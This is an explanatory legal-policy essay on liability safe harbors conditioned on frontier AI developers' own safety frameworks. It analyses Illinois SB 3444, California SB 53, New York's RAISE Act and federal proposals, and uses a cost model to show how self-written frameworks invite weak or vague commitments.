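# Legal Safe Harbors Tied to AI Developers' Own Safety Frameworks, and the Incentive to Write Weak Ones

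## Safety frameworks, liability and what a safe harbor does

A safe harbor is a rule that removes or reduces liability or penalties for anyone who meets stated conditions. Some recent artificial intelligence (AI) bills, including Illinois SB 3444, would offer one to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The condition is a safety framework, a document the developer publishes to explain how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Developers write these frameworks themselves, so they may have a reason to keep their promises few and easy to meet. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, distinguishes protection for AI companies from safe harbors for outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

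### What a framework contains

In most frameworks, the developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises to add safeguards if a model has it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call these promises "if-then commitments" in the second *International AI Safety Report*. The level of ability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold. The version of OpenAI's framework current in December 2025 set one at the point where a model gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promised not to release a model past that point until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

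The safeguards come in two main kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft. Deployment measures, such as filters on what users ask and what the model answers, limit misuse by people with ordinary access. Many frameworks also state when the developer will hold back a release or stop training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve included deployment safeguards, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Seven said they intended to test in a way that brings out a model's full abilities. These counts show only whether a framework covers a topic, not how much the developer promised.

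The promises have had some effect. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers applied heightened safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold. They still consider the effectiveness of frameworks uncertain, partly because outsiders have seldom assessed whether developers comply.

### From voluntary document to legal duty

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more agreed later. Twelve of the twenty had published one by the end of 2025.

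California's legislature first passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025, and their recommendations led to SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the new bill as much narrower than SB 1047. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the framework at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). (The Illinois law is SB 315, not SB 3444.) At the federal level, the approach remains voluntary. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House commitment on internal controls and independent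 audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as a continuation of self-regulation.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the Californian model trusts companies to design their own safety practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the job of verifying those practices. The law does not change the legal position of people injured by AI systems. The law firm Skadden notes in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms. A safe harbor, by contrast, would make a developer's safety framework a ground for removing existing liability.

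### Negligence, recklessness and strict liability

Suppose a developer releases a model without checking how well it writes malicious code. An attacker uses it to build a computer worm that does $1 billion of damage to other people's property. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) discuss a smaller case of this kind in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* and think it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing American law. The $1 billion figure is also the threshold above which current state measures count damage as catastrophic, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

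Such suits usually allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The worm's victims would have to show that a careful developer would have tested the model or added better safeguards, and that doing so would have prevented the damage. Courts give weight to industry standards and customs, but custom isn't decisive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one too, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. The same reasoning could apply to the worm. Suppose $5 million of testing and filtering would have cut the chance of a billion-dollar attack from 2 percent to 1 percent, saving $10 million in expected losses. Leaving it out would then look careless even if every competitor had done the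 same.

The attacker's role complicates the suit because courts tend to treat misuse by a third party as an "intervening cause" that ends the defendant's liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies acknowledge the possibility of serious misuse, which makes it harder to call unforeseeable. A framework that lists cyberattacks among the risks it covers would seem to be such an acknowledgment, so it can be used against the developer in court as well as in its defense. Some courts have nevertheless shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, and the fifty states may well divide over AI in the same way.

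Recklessness is conscious disregard of a serious risk. An example would be a developer that ran the test and whose executives, after staff reported that the model could build worms, released it without safeguards to beat a rival. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because the victims need evidence of what the executives knew. If a statute preserves liability only for reckless or intentional conduct, a developer that never ran the test might be in a better legal position than one that ran it and ignored the result.

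Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but courts hesitate to add new activities, and they typically decline to impose strict liability on a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. That limit fits a model that anyone can download better than one the developer runs on its own servers. Product liability law, which is partly strict in many states, might also reach AI if courts classify models as products. Where liability is strict, following a good framework is not a defense unless a statute makes it one.

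Legislators may still change these rules in either direction. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported in October 2026 on a draft House bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

### The forms of protection, and who has to prove what

Without a safe harbor, a developer sued over the worm could still cite its compliance with regulations or industry standards. But by default, compliance with regulations is only evidence of reasonable care, and a jury may find that the regulations required too little. A safe harbor gives compliance a fixed legal effect, which can take several forms.

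| Form | Effect in the case of the worm | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | The claim fails, however careless the developer was | The developer shows that the statute covers it and covers this kind of claim |
| Affirmative defense | The claim fails if the defense succeeds | The victims prove their case; the developer must raise the defense and prove that it met the conditions |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court assumes that the developer took reasonable care | The developer proves the fact behind the presumption, such as adherence to its framework; the victims must then prove carelessness |
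| Reduced penalties | The developer pays a smaller fine, or damages up to a cap | The regulator or the victims prove the violation or the claim; the developer usually proves whatever earns the reduction |
| Deemed compliance | A regulator treats the developer as having met a second set of rules; the victims' claims stand unless the statute provides otherwise | The developer shows that it met the first set of rules |

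The boundaries between immunities, affirmative defenses and rebuttable presumptions are less clear than a table suggests. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for content their users post, comes close to unconditional immunity. When a statute attaches conditions to an immunity, the developer will normally have to prove that it met them, which makes the immunity much like an affirmative defense. A rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care can also add little protection. Victims suing for negligence must already prove carelessness, so the presumption changes the outcome mainly when the statute also requires unusually strong evidence to overcome it.

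One example of a liability cap is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits liability for a nuclear reactor accident to the maximum insurance available to the industry. As Kierans and colleagues observe, the cap does not limit the damage an accident can do. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes close to deemed compliance. The code is not binding, but developers may sign and follow it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Developers that don't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", in the words of the Act that Kodama and Chen quote, and under official guidance, they can expect more requests for information. Signing therefore spares a developer much of the work of proving compliance from scratch.

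### What a safe harbor buys and what it costs

One argument for safe harbors is that they give developers certainty. A developer cannot know today how fifty states will define its duty of care, and it may hold back a useful model for fear of a lawsuit it would have won. Much of the benefit of a new model also goes to people other than its developer, so liability for the harms alone could discourage releases that do more good than harm. However, a legislature could remove much of the uncertainty without excusing developers from any liability, by specifying the precautions that reasonable care requires.

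Under negligence law, a company that investigates a danger and records its findings creates evidence for future plaintiffs, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that some companies may prefer not to look. Protecting developers that test and publish would weaken this motive, which is another argument for a safe harbor. They suggest three remedies: a duty to investigate and document risks, a rule that documentation counts as evidence of care, and strict liability for some risks. The first and third give developers no protection, so the disclosure problem calls for a remedy, but not necessarily a safe harbor.

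A safe harbor can also encourage precaution. A developer may skip a safeguard that costs $5 million and offers only an uncertain improvement in its chances before a future jury, but a definite legal reward could make the safeguard worth buying. Kierans and colleagues take the Price-Anderson Act as a sign that liability caps can lead companies to accept demanding safety standards voluntarily. The argument depends on what the standard requires, because a legal reward can induce a developer to buy a safeguard only if the safeguard is a condition of the reward.

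A safe harbor shifts losses onto the people whose property the worm destroyed. If the protection is complete, they or their insurers bear the whole billion dollars. It also weakens deterrence, because a developer that has met the conditions gains nothing in court from taking further precautions. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that conditional shields could "ossify" safety practices while the understanding of AI safety is still young. Ordinary negligence law has an advantage here, because a court can decide after the event what care was reasonable, including care that no rule had yet required. NTIA reports that some of those it consulted doubted whether safe harbors for AI companies would be appropriate. One of them, The Future Society, warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission audits to evade liability.

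The deterrence lost is less than the full billion, though. Victims may never learn that an AI model was involved, most viable suits settle, and judgments can take years. A developer with $300 million in assets cannot pay more than that. A safe harbor therefore removes part of an already imperfect incentive, and whether the public gets enough in return depends on the terms.

### Four questions to ask of any safe harbor

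A legislature, an agency, a standards body or the developer itself may write the standard for a safe harbor. Only a developer that writes its own standard can make protection easier to get by editing the document.

A standard has a content floor if it sets a minimum that a framework must require of its author before the law will recognise it. A list of topics does not set that minimum. For example, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to describe how it approaches thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer could choose a strict threshold or a lax one. Gaps in existing frameworks suggest some of what a floor might cover. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that even the fuller recent frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

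An outsider can carry out a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer did what it promised in its framework, or an adequacy assessment, which checks whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. A developer with a weak framework can pass the audit and fail the assessment. There may also be no regular check of either kind. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general.

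A standard for safety frameworks that is tolerable when meeting it earns the developer a small discount on penalties may be far too weak when meeting it earns immunity. Forgiving a $1 million fine in exchange for a thin framework costs the public little, but extinguishing the claims of the worm's victims in exchange for the same framework costs them up to a thousand times as much.

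## AI bills and laws that rely on a developer's own framework

Illinois SB 3444 would have let a developer defeat claims like those of the worm's victims by publishing and following a framework it wrote itself. State senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it for a time, but it stalled in May. California and New York also require large developers to write frameworks, but their laws fine developers for breaking their own frameworks and do not affect victims' claims.

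### Which harms SB 3444 covers

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, protects developers only against liability for "critical harms". A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. A frontier model must also have caused or "materially enabled" the harm, either through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct that involves no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing.

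SB 3444 uses a billion-dollar threshold to define losses that a developer need not pay for, whereas other state laws use one to define risks that a developer must manage. A careless developer would face ordinary negligence suits over $900 million of damage but could escape them at $1 billion. The bill doesn't require any single victim to have lost that much, so a small firm that lost $40,000 to the worm could lose its claim because other victims' losses brought the total to $1 billion. In court, the developer would therefore want to show that the damage reached the threshold, and the victims would want to show that it didn't.

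Very large losses arguably warrant different treatment, since they could bankrupt a developer and exceed any insurance it can buy. The Price-Anderson Act caps liability for nuclear accidents, but the nuclear industry still pays up to the cap. SB 3444 has no cap, insurance requirement or compensation fund.

Whether the shield covers the worm depends on the words "no meaningful human intervention." An attacker who guided the model step by step plainly intervened, so the victims' claims would probably survive. The shield is more likely to apply if the attacker gave an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) one broad instruction, and the agent found the targets, wrote the worm and released it. Even then, a court might consider the instruction meaningful intervention. The shield is most likely to apply if nobody told the model to attack anything, in which case no human wrongdoer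 shares the blame. For weapons, the bill doesn't require the absence of human intervention, so a developer could claim protection even if terrorists planned the whole attack.

### What a developer must publish and follow

A developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets the bill's conditions. It must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework, and adhered to it before releasing the model. When it released the model, it must have published a transparency report summarizing the results of its assessments and what it did about any risks it found.

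The protocol needs only "a high-level summary" of seven topics:

- testing procedures
- risk thresholds
- safeguards, and how the developer judges their effectiveness
- the use of outside assessors
- cybersecurity
- monitoring after release
- the process for deciding when a model needs further assessment

A developer can cover some of these topics without promising much. For thresholds, the bill requires "an illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take", which doesn't commit the developer to any of them. The developer must also explain "whether and how" it will use outside assessors, so a statement that it will use none appears to be enough.

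No clause in the bill makes the protection depend on whether the protocol is adequate. The closest one requires the developer to describe how it assesses its own safeguards, but a developer could comply by accurately describing a poor method. No agency reviews the protocol either. Victims could argue that a completely empty document doesn't qualify as a protocol, because the bill defines a protocol as a record of measures to "manage, assess, and mitigate" risk. A court could agree, but the argument is much weaker against a document that describes real but lax measures.

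The duty to adhere to the protocol also seems to stop too early. The bill requires adherence "prior to the release of the frontier model", although one of the seven topics is monitoring after release. On the most natural reading, a developer that promised to watch for attacks but stopped a week after release would keep its protection. The bill also has no rule about revisions, so a developer could apparently weaken its protocol shortly before a release and rely on the new version.

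SB 3444 lets a developer make "appropriate redactions" to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information, and doesn't require it to explain them or keep the full text. If the developer redacts a threshold, the public cannot tell whether the developer later crossed it. Victims might obtain the original in a lawsuit if the developer still has it.

### Ways to qualify without the usual steps

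The publication and adherence duties "do not apply" if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated. The comparison covers both capabilities and risks of critical harm, and the earlier evaluation must have been "substantially similar" to what the bill requires. The exemption is sensible in that a minor update shouldn't need a new set of documents. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and may do so before running the tests that would reveal a difference. A court could reject an implausible judgment as not "reasonably" made, but only after the harm.

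A developer can also qualify by being deemed compliant if it has produced a protocol "in a manner substantially similar" to the bill's requirements and takes one of two further steps. It can agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article behind the EU Code of Practice. Or it can sign an agreement with a US federal agency that gives the agency access to its models, facilitates evaluations and allows the government to release information about models already on the market.

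Under either option, the developer must sign an agreement, but the bill doesn't require it to honor the EU commitments or do well in the federal evaluation. This clause also doesn't repeat the duty to follow the protocol. Read literally, the clause could protect a developer that signed the EU code and then broke both the code and its own protocol. A court might resist that result, but only by adding a condition that the legislature left out.

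A developer that chooses the federal option must certify the agreement to the Illinois attorney general, and a materially false certification violates the act. The bill sets no penalty for the violation.

A separate clause treats a developer as compliant with the whole act if it complies with another state's substantially similar framework law. California had already enacted SB 53 when Cunningham filed SB 3444, so if SB 53 counts as similar, a developer that complied with it could receive the Illinois shield without doing anything new. The act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers.

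### The worm under SB 3444

Suppose Illinois had enacted the bill and the worm came from an agent acting on a single broad instruction. The developer had skipped the $5 million of testing and filtering, and the victims sue for negligence under Illinois law.

Plaintiffs must first prove carelessness and causation, as in any negligence case. They have a good argument on carelessness, because the developer skipped precautions that would have cost only half as much as the losses they were expected to prevent.

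The developer then invokes the shield. SB 3444 doesn't allocate the burden of proof, so the usual rule for conditional immunities would probably apply, and the developer would have to show that:

- the damage reached $1 billion;
- the agent's conduct would have been a crime and involved no meaningful human intervention;
- its protocol covered the seven topics, and it followed the protocol until release;
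- it published the transparency report on time.

The documents should be easy to produce. The first two points could be more awkward, because the developer would be telling the court that its model had committed a billion-dollar crime largely on its own.

It is less clear who must prove recklessness. The clause shields a developer only if it was not reckless, so a court might require the developer to prove that it was not, but it might equally require the victims to prove that it was. Either way, a developer that never ran the test is less likely to have an alarming result in its files. If the shield applies, the victims recover nothing, even though they proved everything that negligence law requires.

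The wording of one sentence in the protocol can change the outcome. If the developer had promised to test every model for its ability to write malicious code and then skipped the test, it would lose its liability shield, and the victims could recover damages under ordinary negligence law. If it had promised such tests only where it considered them appropriate, the victims would struggle to show that it broke the protocol.

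The Illinois immunity also would not automatically have applied to claims under other states' laws. The worm's victims would live in many states, and some could sue under their own state's law.

### OpenAI's support and withdrawal

*Wired* reported OpenAI's support for SB 3444 in April 2026, in an article that *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes at length. Until then, OpenAI had mostly opposed bills that could increase developers' liability. Several policy experts told *Wired* that the bill was more extreme than those OpenAI had supported before. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said 90 percent of people in the group's Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as Wisor described it, was about exemption in general, so the poll is weak evidence of how people view a liability shield with conditions.

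OpenAI defended the bill by saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). It is hard to see how the bill would have reduced the risk much, because Illinois would have been granting immunity for publishing frameworks, which most of the likely beneficiaries already did. The California legislature had already found, in SB 53, that the major developers were publishing them voluntarily.

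Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's reach, since it did not affect claims for smaller harms or for reckless or intentional conduct. Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would set up incident reporting, make developers liable for certain harms to children, and require them to publish a safety and child protection plan.

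Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible". Weil objected that developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, so protecting developers from liability for anything short of recklessness sets a very low bar. Lior's comparison assumes that courts would treat frontier AI as a highly dangerous activity, which they may be reluctant to do. Weil's objection doesn't depend on that assumption, because the bill would also remove liability for ordinary negligence.

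In written testimony to the Illinois Senate on May 12, OpenAI then withdrew its support for the liability protections and endorsed legislation requiring third-party audits, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). X-Risk Daily is an automatically generated newsletter, so its report is weaker evidence than the testimony itself.

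The bill never got out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) lists three extensions of the bill's committee deadline. The last recorded action was on May 22, when the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee. Illinois has since enacted a different law, SB 315.

### Fines for breaking a framework in California and New York

Under SB 3444, a developer that wrote no protocol would go without the shield, whereas California's SB 53 makes a framework compulsory for large developers. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one, according to the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their frameworks must describe their approach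 to ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, internal governance and risks from using models inside the company.

A large developer must also:

- review its framework at least once a year;
- publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about whether it complies with its framework, although reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

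Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The listed violations include cases where a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a developer that broke the same promise for several models might face several fines.

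The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. The July 2025 draft required developers to describe their measures "in specific detail" and, under a committee amendment, to undergo annual audits, starting in 2030, of compliance with their own protocols. Even that draft did "not prescribe any particular standards" for the plans, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The final text dropped the audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million, the San Francisco Public Press reported. It also narrowed whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers those employees if they report a violation of the act, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but not an engineer outside the safety team who reports the same failure.

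New York's RAISE Act follows the same model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's ten topics but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one. A developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later violation. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

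New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services and gives it power to make rules. The statute specifically mentions additional reporting and publication requirements, such as sending frameworks to the office, so the office could make developers disclose more. It is much less clear whether the office could require a particular threshold or safeguard, because none of the ten topics sets a minimum level of safety for the rules to implement.

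| | Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a framework compulsory? | No, but the shield normally requires one | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
| Required detail | "High-level summary" of seven topics | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | How the developer handles ten topics, "in detail" |
| Redactions | Allowed if "appropriate" | The developer must describe and justify them where possible, and keep the full text for five years | Same as California |
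| Consequence of breaking the framework | Loss of the shield, if the breach came before release | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| Victims' negligence claims | Barred for critical harms | Unchanged | Unchanged |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both state that they do not limit rights or remedies under existing law. The RAISE Act also creates no private right to sue over a violation, and under it a developer may still argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. If the worm's developer had skipped a test it promised in its framework, the attorney general could seek a fine. The victims could still sue for the whole billion dollars, and could probably cite the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. If the developer had kept every promise in a lax framework, it would avoid the fine but could still be sued for negligence.

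None of the three texts sets a minimum standard for a framework's content, so a developer can reduce its risk of being fined or losing its liability shield by promising less. In California and New York, a court hearing a victim's lawsuit can still find that following a weak framework was careless. SB 3444 would have prevented courts from deciding that question for the largest harms.

### OpenAI's request for deemed compliance in California

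On August 11, 2025, while SB 53 was still before the California legislature, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking the state to recognize compliance with international and federal frameworks as "sufficient for state law compliance". *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025), a critical essay that quotes the letter, shows that OpenAI meant the EU Code of Practice, which it had said it would sign, and testing by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to which it had already agreed. Six months later, SB 3444 in Illinois offered much the same two options, so OpenAI might have qualified for that bill's shield largely through commitments it had already made.

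Lehane argued that national bodies can carry out reviews that a state cannot, such as national security evaluations that depend on classified information. The essay concedes that this is partly true but objects that OpenAI was asking for substitution and calling it "harmonization". Harmonization would align definitions and reduce duplicate paperwork while each government kept its power to enforce, whereas substitution would remove California's power to enforce its own rules. The essay also argues that the EU code requires less public disclosure than SB 53, and that CAISI's tests focus on national security and need not produce public results.

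The objection about disclosure seems the strongest, because SB 53 mainly requires publication. A developer could cooperate fully with federal testers without telling Californians what it had promised. The essay is less persuasive when it describes OpenAI's request as one for legal immunity. Judging by the quoted passages, OpenAI was asking to be treated as compliant with state regulation, and victims could still have sued.

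California adopted a much narrower version of this idea. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal standard as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules, but only if the standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses this option and then fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. The law allows no federal substitute for the duties to write, publish and follow a framework. New York adopted a similar rule and also requires developers to send it copies of their federal incident reports. In both states, a developer is deemed compliant only if it meets the federal standard, whereas SB 3444 required only an agreement.

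### Federal proposals

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect AI developers that publish documentation about their models, but only when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the systems in their work. NBC News reports that the bill would not cover self-driving vehicles or protect developers that act recklessly or commit willful misconduct. Lummis argues that professionals are ultimately responsible for the advice they give.

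Documentation has a clearer purpose under the RISE Act than a framework has under SB 3444. A doctor who knows how often a model misses a drug interaction can decide whether to rely on it, and can be held responsible for that decision. The worm's victims never chose to use the model, so a published framework would not have helped them avoid the harm. The argument for the RISE Act still depends on the documents being accurate and detailed enough for the professional to use.

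The Trump administration's position on developer liability shifted during 2026. An earlier federal policy framework, described by The Fulcrum, would not have held developers responsible when third parties misused their tools. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged the House Financial Services Committee not to give AI labs "a blank check on liability" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Bessent said the labs were asking for an exemption, but the recent request that Bracken mentions was narrower. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked on voluntary standards, which sounds more like permission to coordinate than protection from victims' claims. A week later, Bessent said again that the government would not provide a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI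 is going to destroy humanity*).

The administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but existing law may not cover the hardest cases. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that it remains unsettled whether developers are legally responsible for securing their models against misuse. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Weil's warning that an agent could commit what would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being legally responsible. SB 3444's second category of critical harm consists of this kind of conduct. Shielding developers from liability for it might remove little liability today, but could also prevent courts from developing such liability.

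Several proposals in Congress would increase liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, opening them to product liability claims, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that their bill would impose civil and criminal liability and also cover those who operate the agents. A court applying it to the worm would have to decide what limits were reasonable, regardless of what the developer's framework required.

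Representative Lori Trahan's proposal goes further. On October 7, 2026, she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which is meant to clarify developers' liability for harm caused by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. If the worm came from an agent covered by the draft, the developer could not escape liability by showing that it had followed its own framework, however strict.

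Congress could also weaken state liability without enacting an explicit safe harbor. In June 2026, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Negligence law is mostly state law too, so the effect on the worm's victims would depend heavily on the bill's wording. A bill that displaced only state AI statutes would end California's fines but leave the victims' negligence claims intact. A bill that also displaced negligence claims could shield developers without even requiring a framework.

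## Why a developer might write a weaker framework

A developer that earns protection by following its own framework has a reason to promise only what it would have done anyway. The strength of that reason depends on what precautions cost, how much liability the protection removes, and whether the law sets minimum requirements for the framework's content. A small calculation with invented figures helps to separate these effects. The $1 billion of harm it uses matches the threshold in SB 3444.

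### Care under full liability

The developer makes two choices. It decides how much care to take before releasing an AI model, measured in units and called x. It also writes a standard into its framework, measured in the same units and called s. A unit of care might be a round of testing and filtering, and each one costs $10 million. With no care at all, the release has a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Each unit halves that chance:

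chance of harm = 0.10 × 2^(−x)

| Units of care (x) | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 10% | $100m | $100m |
| 1 | $10m | 5% | $50m | $60m |
| 2 | $20m | 2.5% | $25m | $45m |
| 3 | $30m | 1.25% | $12.5m | $42.5m |
| 4 | $40m | 0.625% | $6.25m | $46.25m |
| 5 | $50m | 0.3125% | $3.125m | $53.125m |

If the developer must pay for all the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless, the last column is its own expected bill, so it takes three units of care. This is also the cheapest outcome for society. The third unit costs $10 million and prevents $12.5 million of expected harm, while a fourth would cost another $10 million and prevent only $6.25 million.

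Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes regardless of what it wrote in its framework. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argues for strict liability partly for this reason. If developers are liable only when they omit a listed precaution, they will focus on what the list requires. If they must pay for all the harm, they also have a reason to look for precautions that nobody has listed yet.

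### Immunity with and without a content floor

Suppose a statute gives immunity to any developer whose care is at least as high as its written standard (x ≥ s). Taking more care than the standard requires saves the developer nothing. If the statute sets no minimum for that standard, the developer writes a standard of zero, takes no care and keeps its immunity. It avoids the $42.5 million it would have expected to pay under full liability, and society bears $100 million of expected harm.

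SB 3444 was less generous than this, because a reckless developer would have lost the shield. If releasing a model with no care at all counts as reckless, the exclusion in effect requires one unit of care, so the developer spends $10 million and the victims bear $50 million. That low requirement is a larger problem than the difficulty of proving recklessness. Anat Lior told Munis that intentional wrongdoing involving AI will be very hard to prove. Recklessness may not be much easier, but in this calculation, with any chance of proof above 10 percent, a developer that took no care would expect to pay more than the $10 million that one unit costs.

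Higher floors give these results:

| Content floor | What the developer does | Developer's expected cost | Harm left with victims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Takes the shield, no care | $0 | $100m | $100m |
| 1 | Takes the shield, 1 unit | $10m | $50m | $60m |
| 2 | Takes the shield, 2 units | $20m | $25m | $45m |
| 3 | Takes the shield, 3 units | $30m | $12.5m | $42.5m |
| 4 | Takes the shield, 4 units | $40m | $6.25m | $46.25m |
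| 5 | Declines the shield, 3 units | $42.5m | $0 | $42.5m |

With a floor of three units, the developer takes the same care as under full liability, but the victims bear $12.5 million that the developer would otherwise have paid. With a floor of four, the developer spends $40 million to avoid paying $42.5 million, even though the fourth unit costs more than the harm it prevents. With a floor of five, qualifying for the safe harbor costs $50 million, so the developer does better to accept liability.

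In this example, the developer does no damage by declining the safe harbor, because full liability already leads it to take three units of care. But its ability to decline limits how much care a legislature can obtain. Immunity is worth $42.5 million to this developer, so it will not accept a required minimum above 4.25 units.

### Vague wording

The example so far assumes that victims can always prove the developer fell short of its standard. Suppose instead that the law sets a floor of three units, and the developer's framework promises three in terms so loose that victims could prove a breach only one time in four. Keeping the promise still costs $30 million. Taking only one unit costs $10 million plus a quarter of the $50 million expected harm, for a total of $22.5 million. The developer therefore promises three units and takes one. If the chance of proof falls to one in ten, it takes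 none.

The developer will keep its three-unit promise only if victims have at least a 40 percent chance of proving a breach. A content floor therefore has to require promises to be clear as well as strict. Otherwise the developer can meet the floor with a vaguely worded promise and still recover most of the savings.

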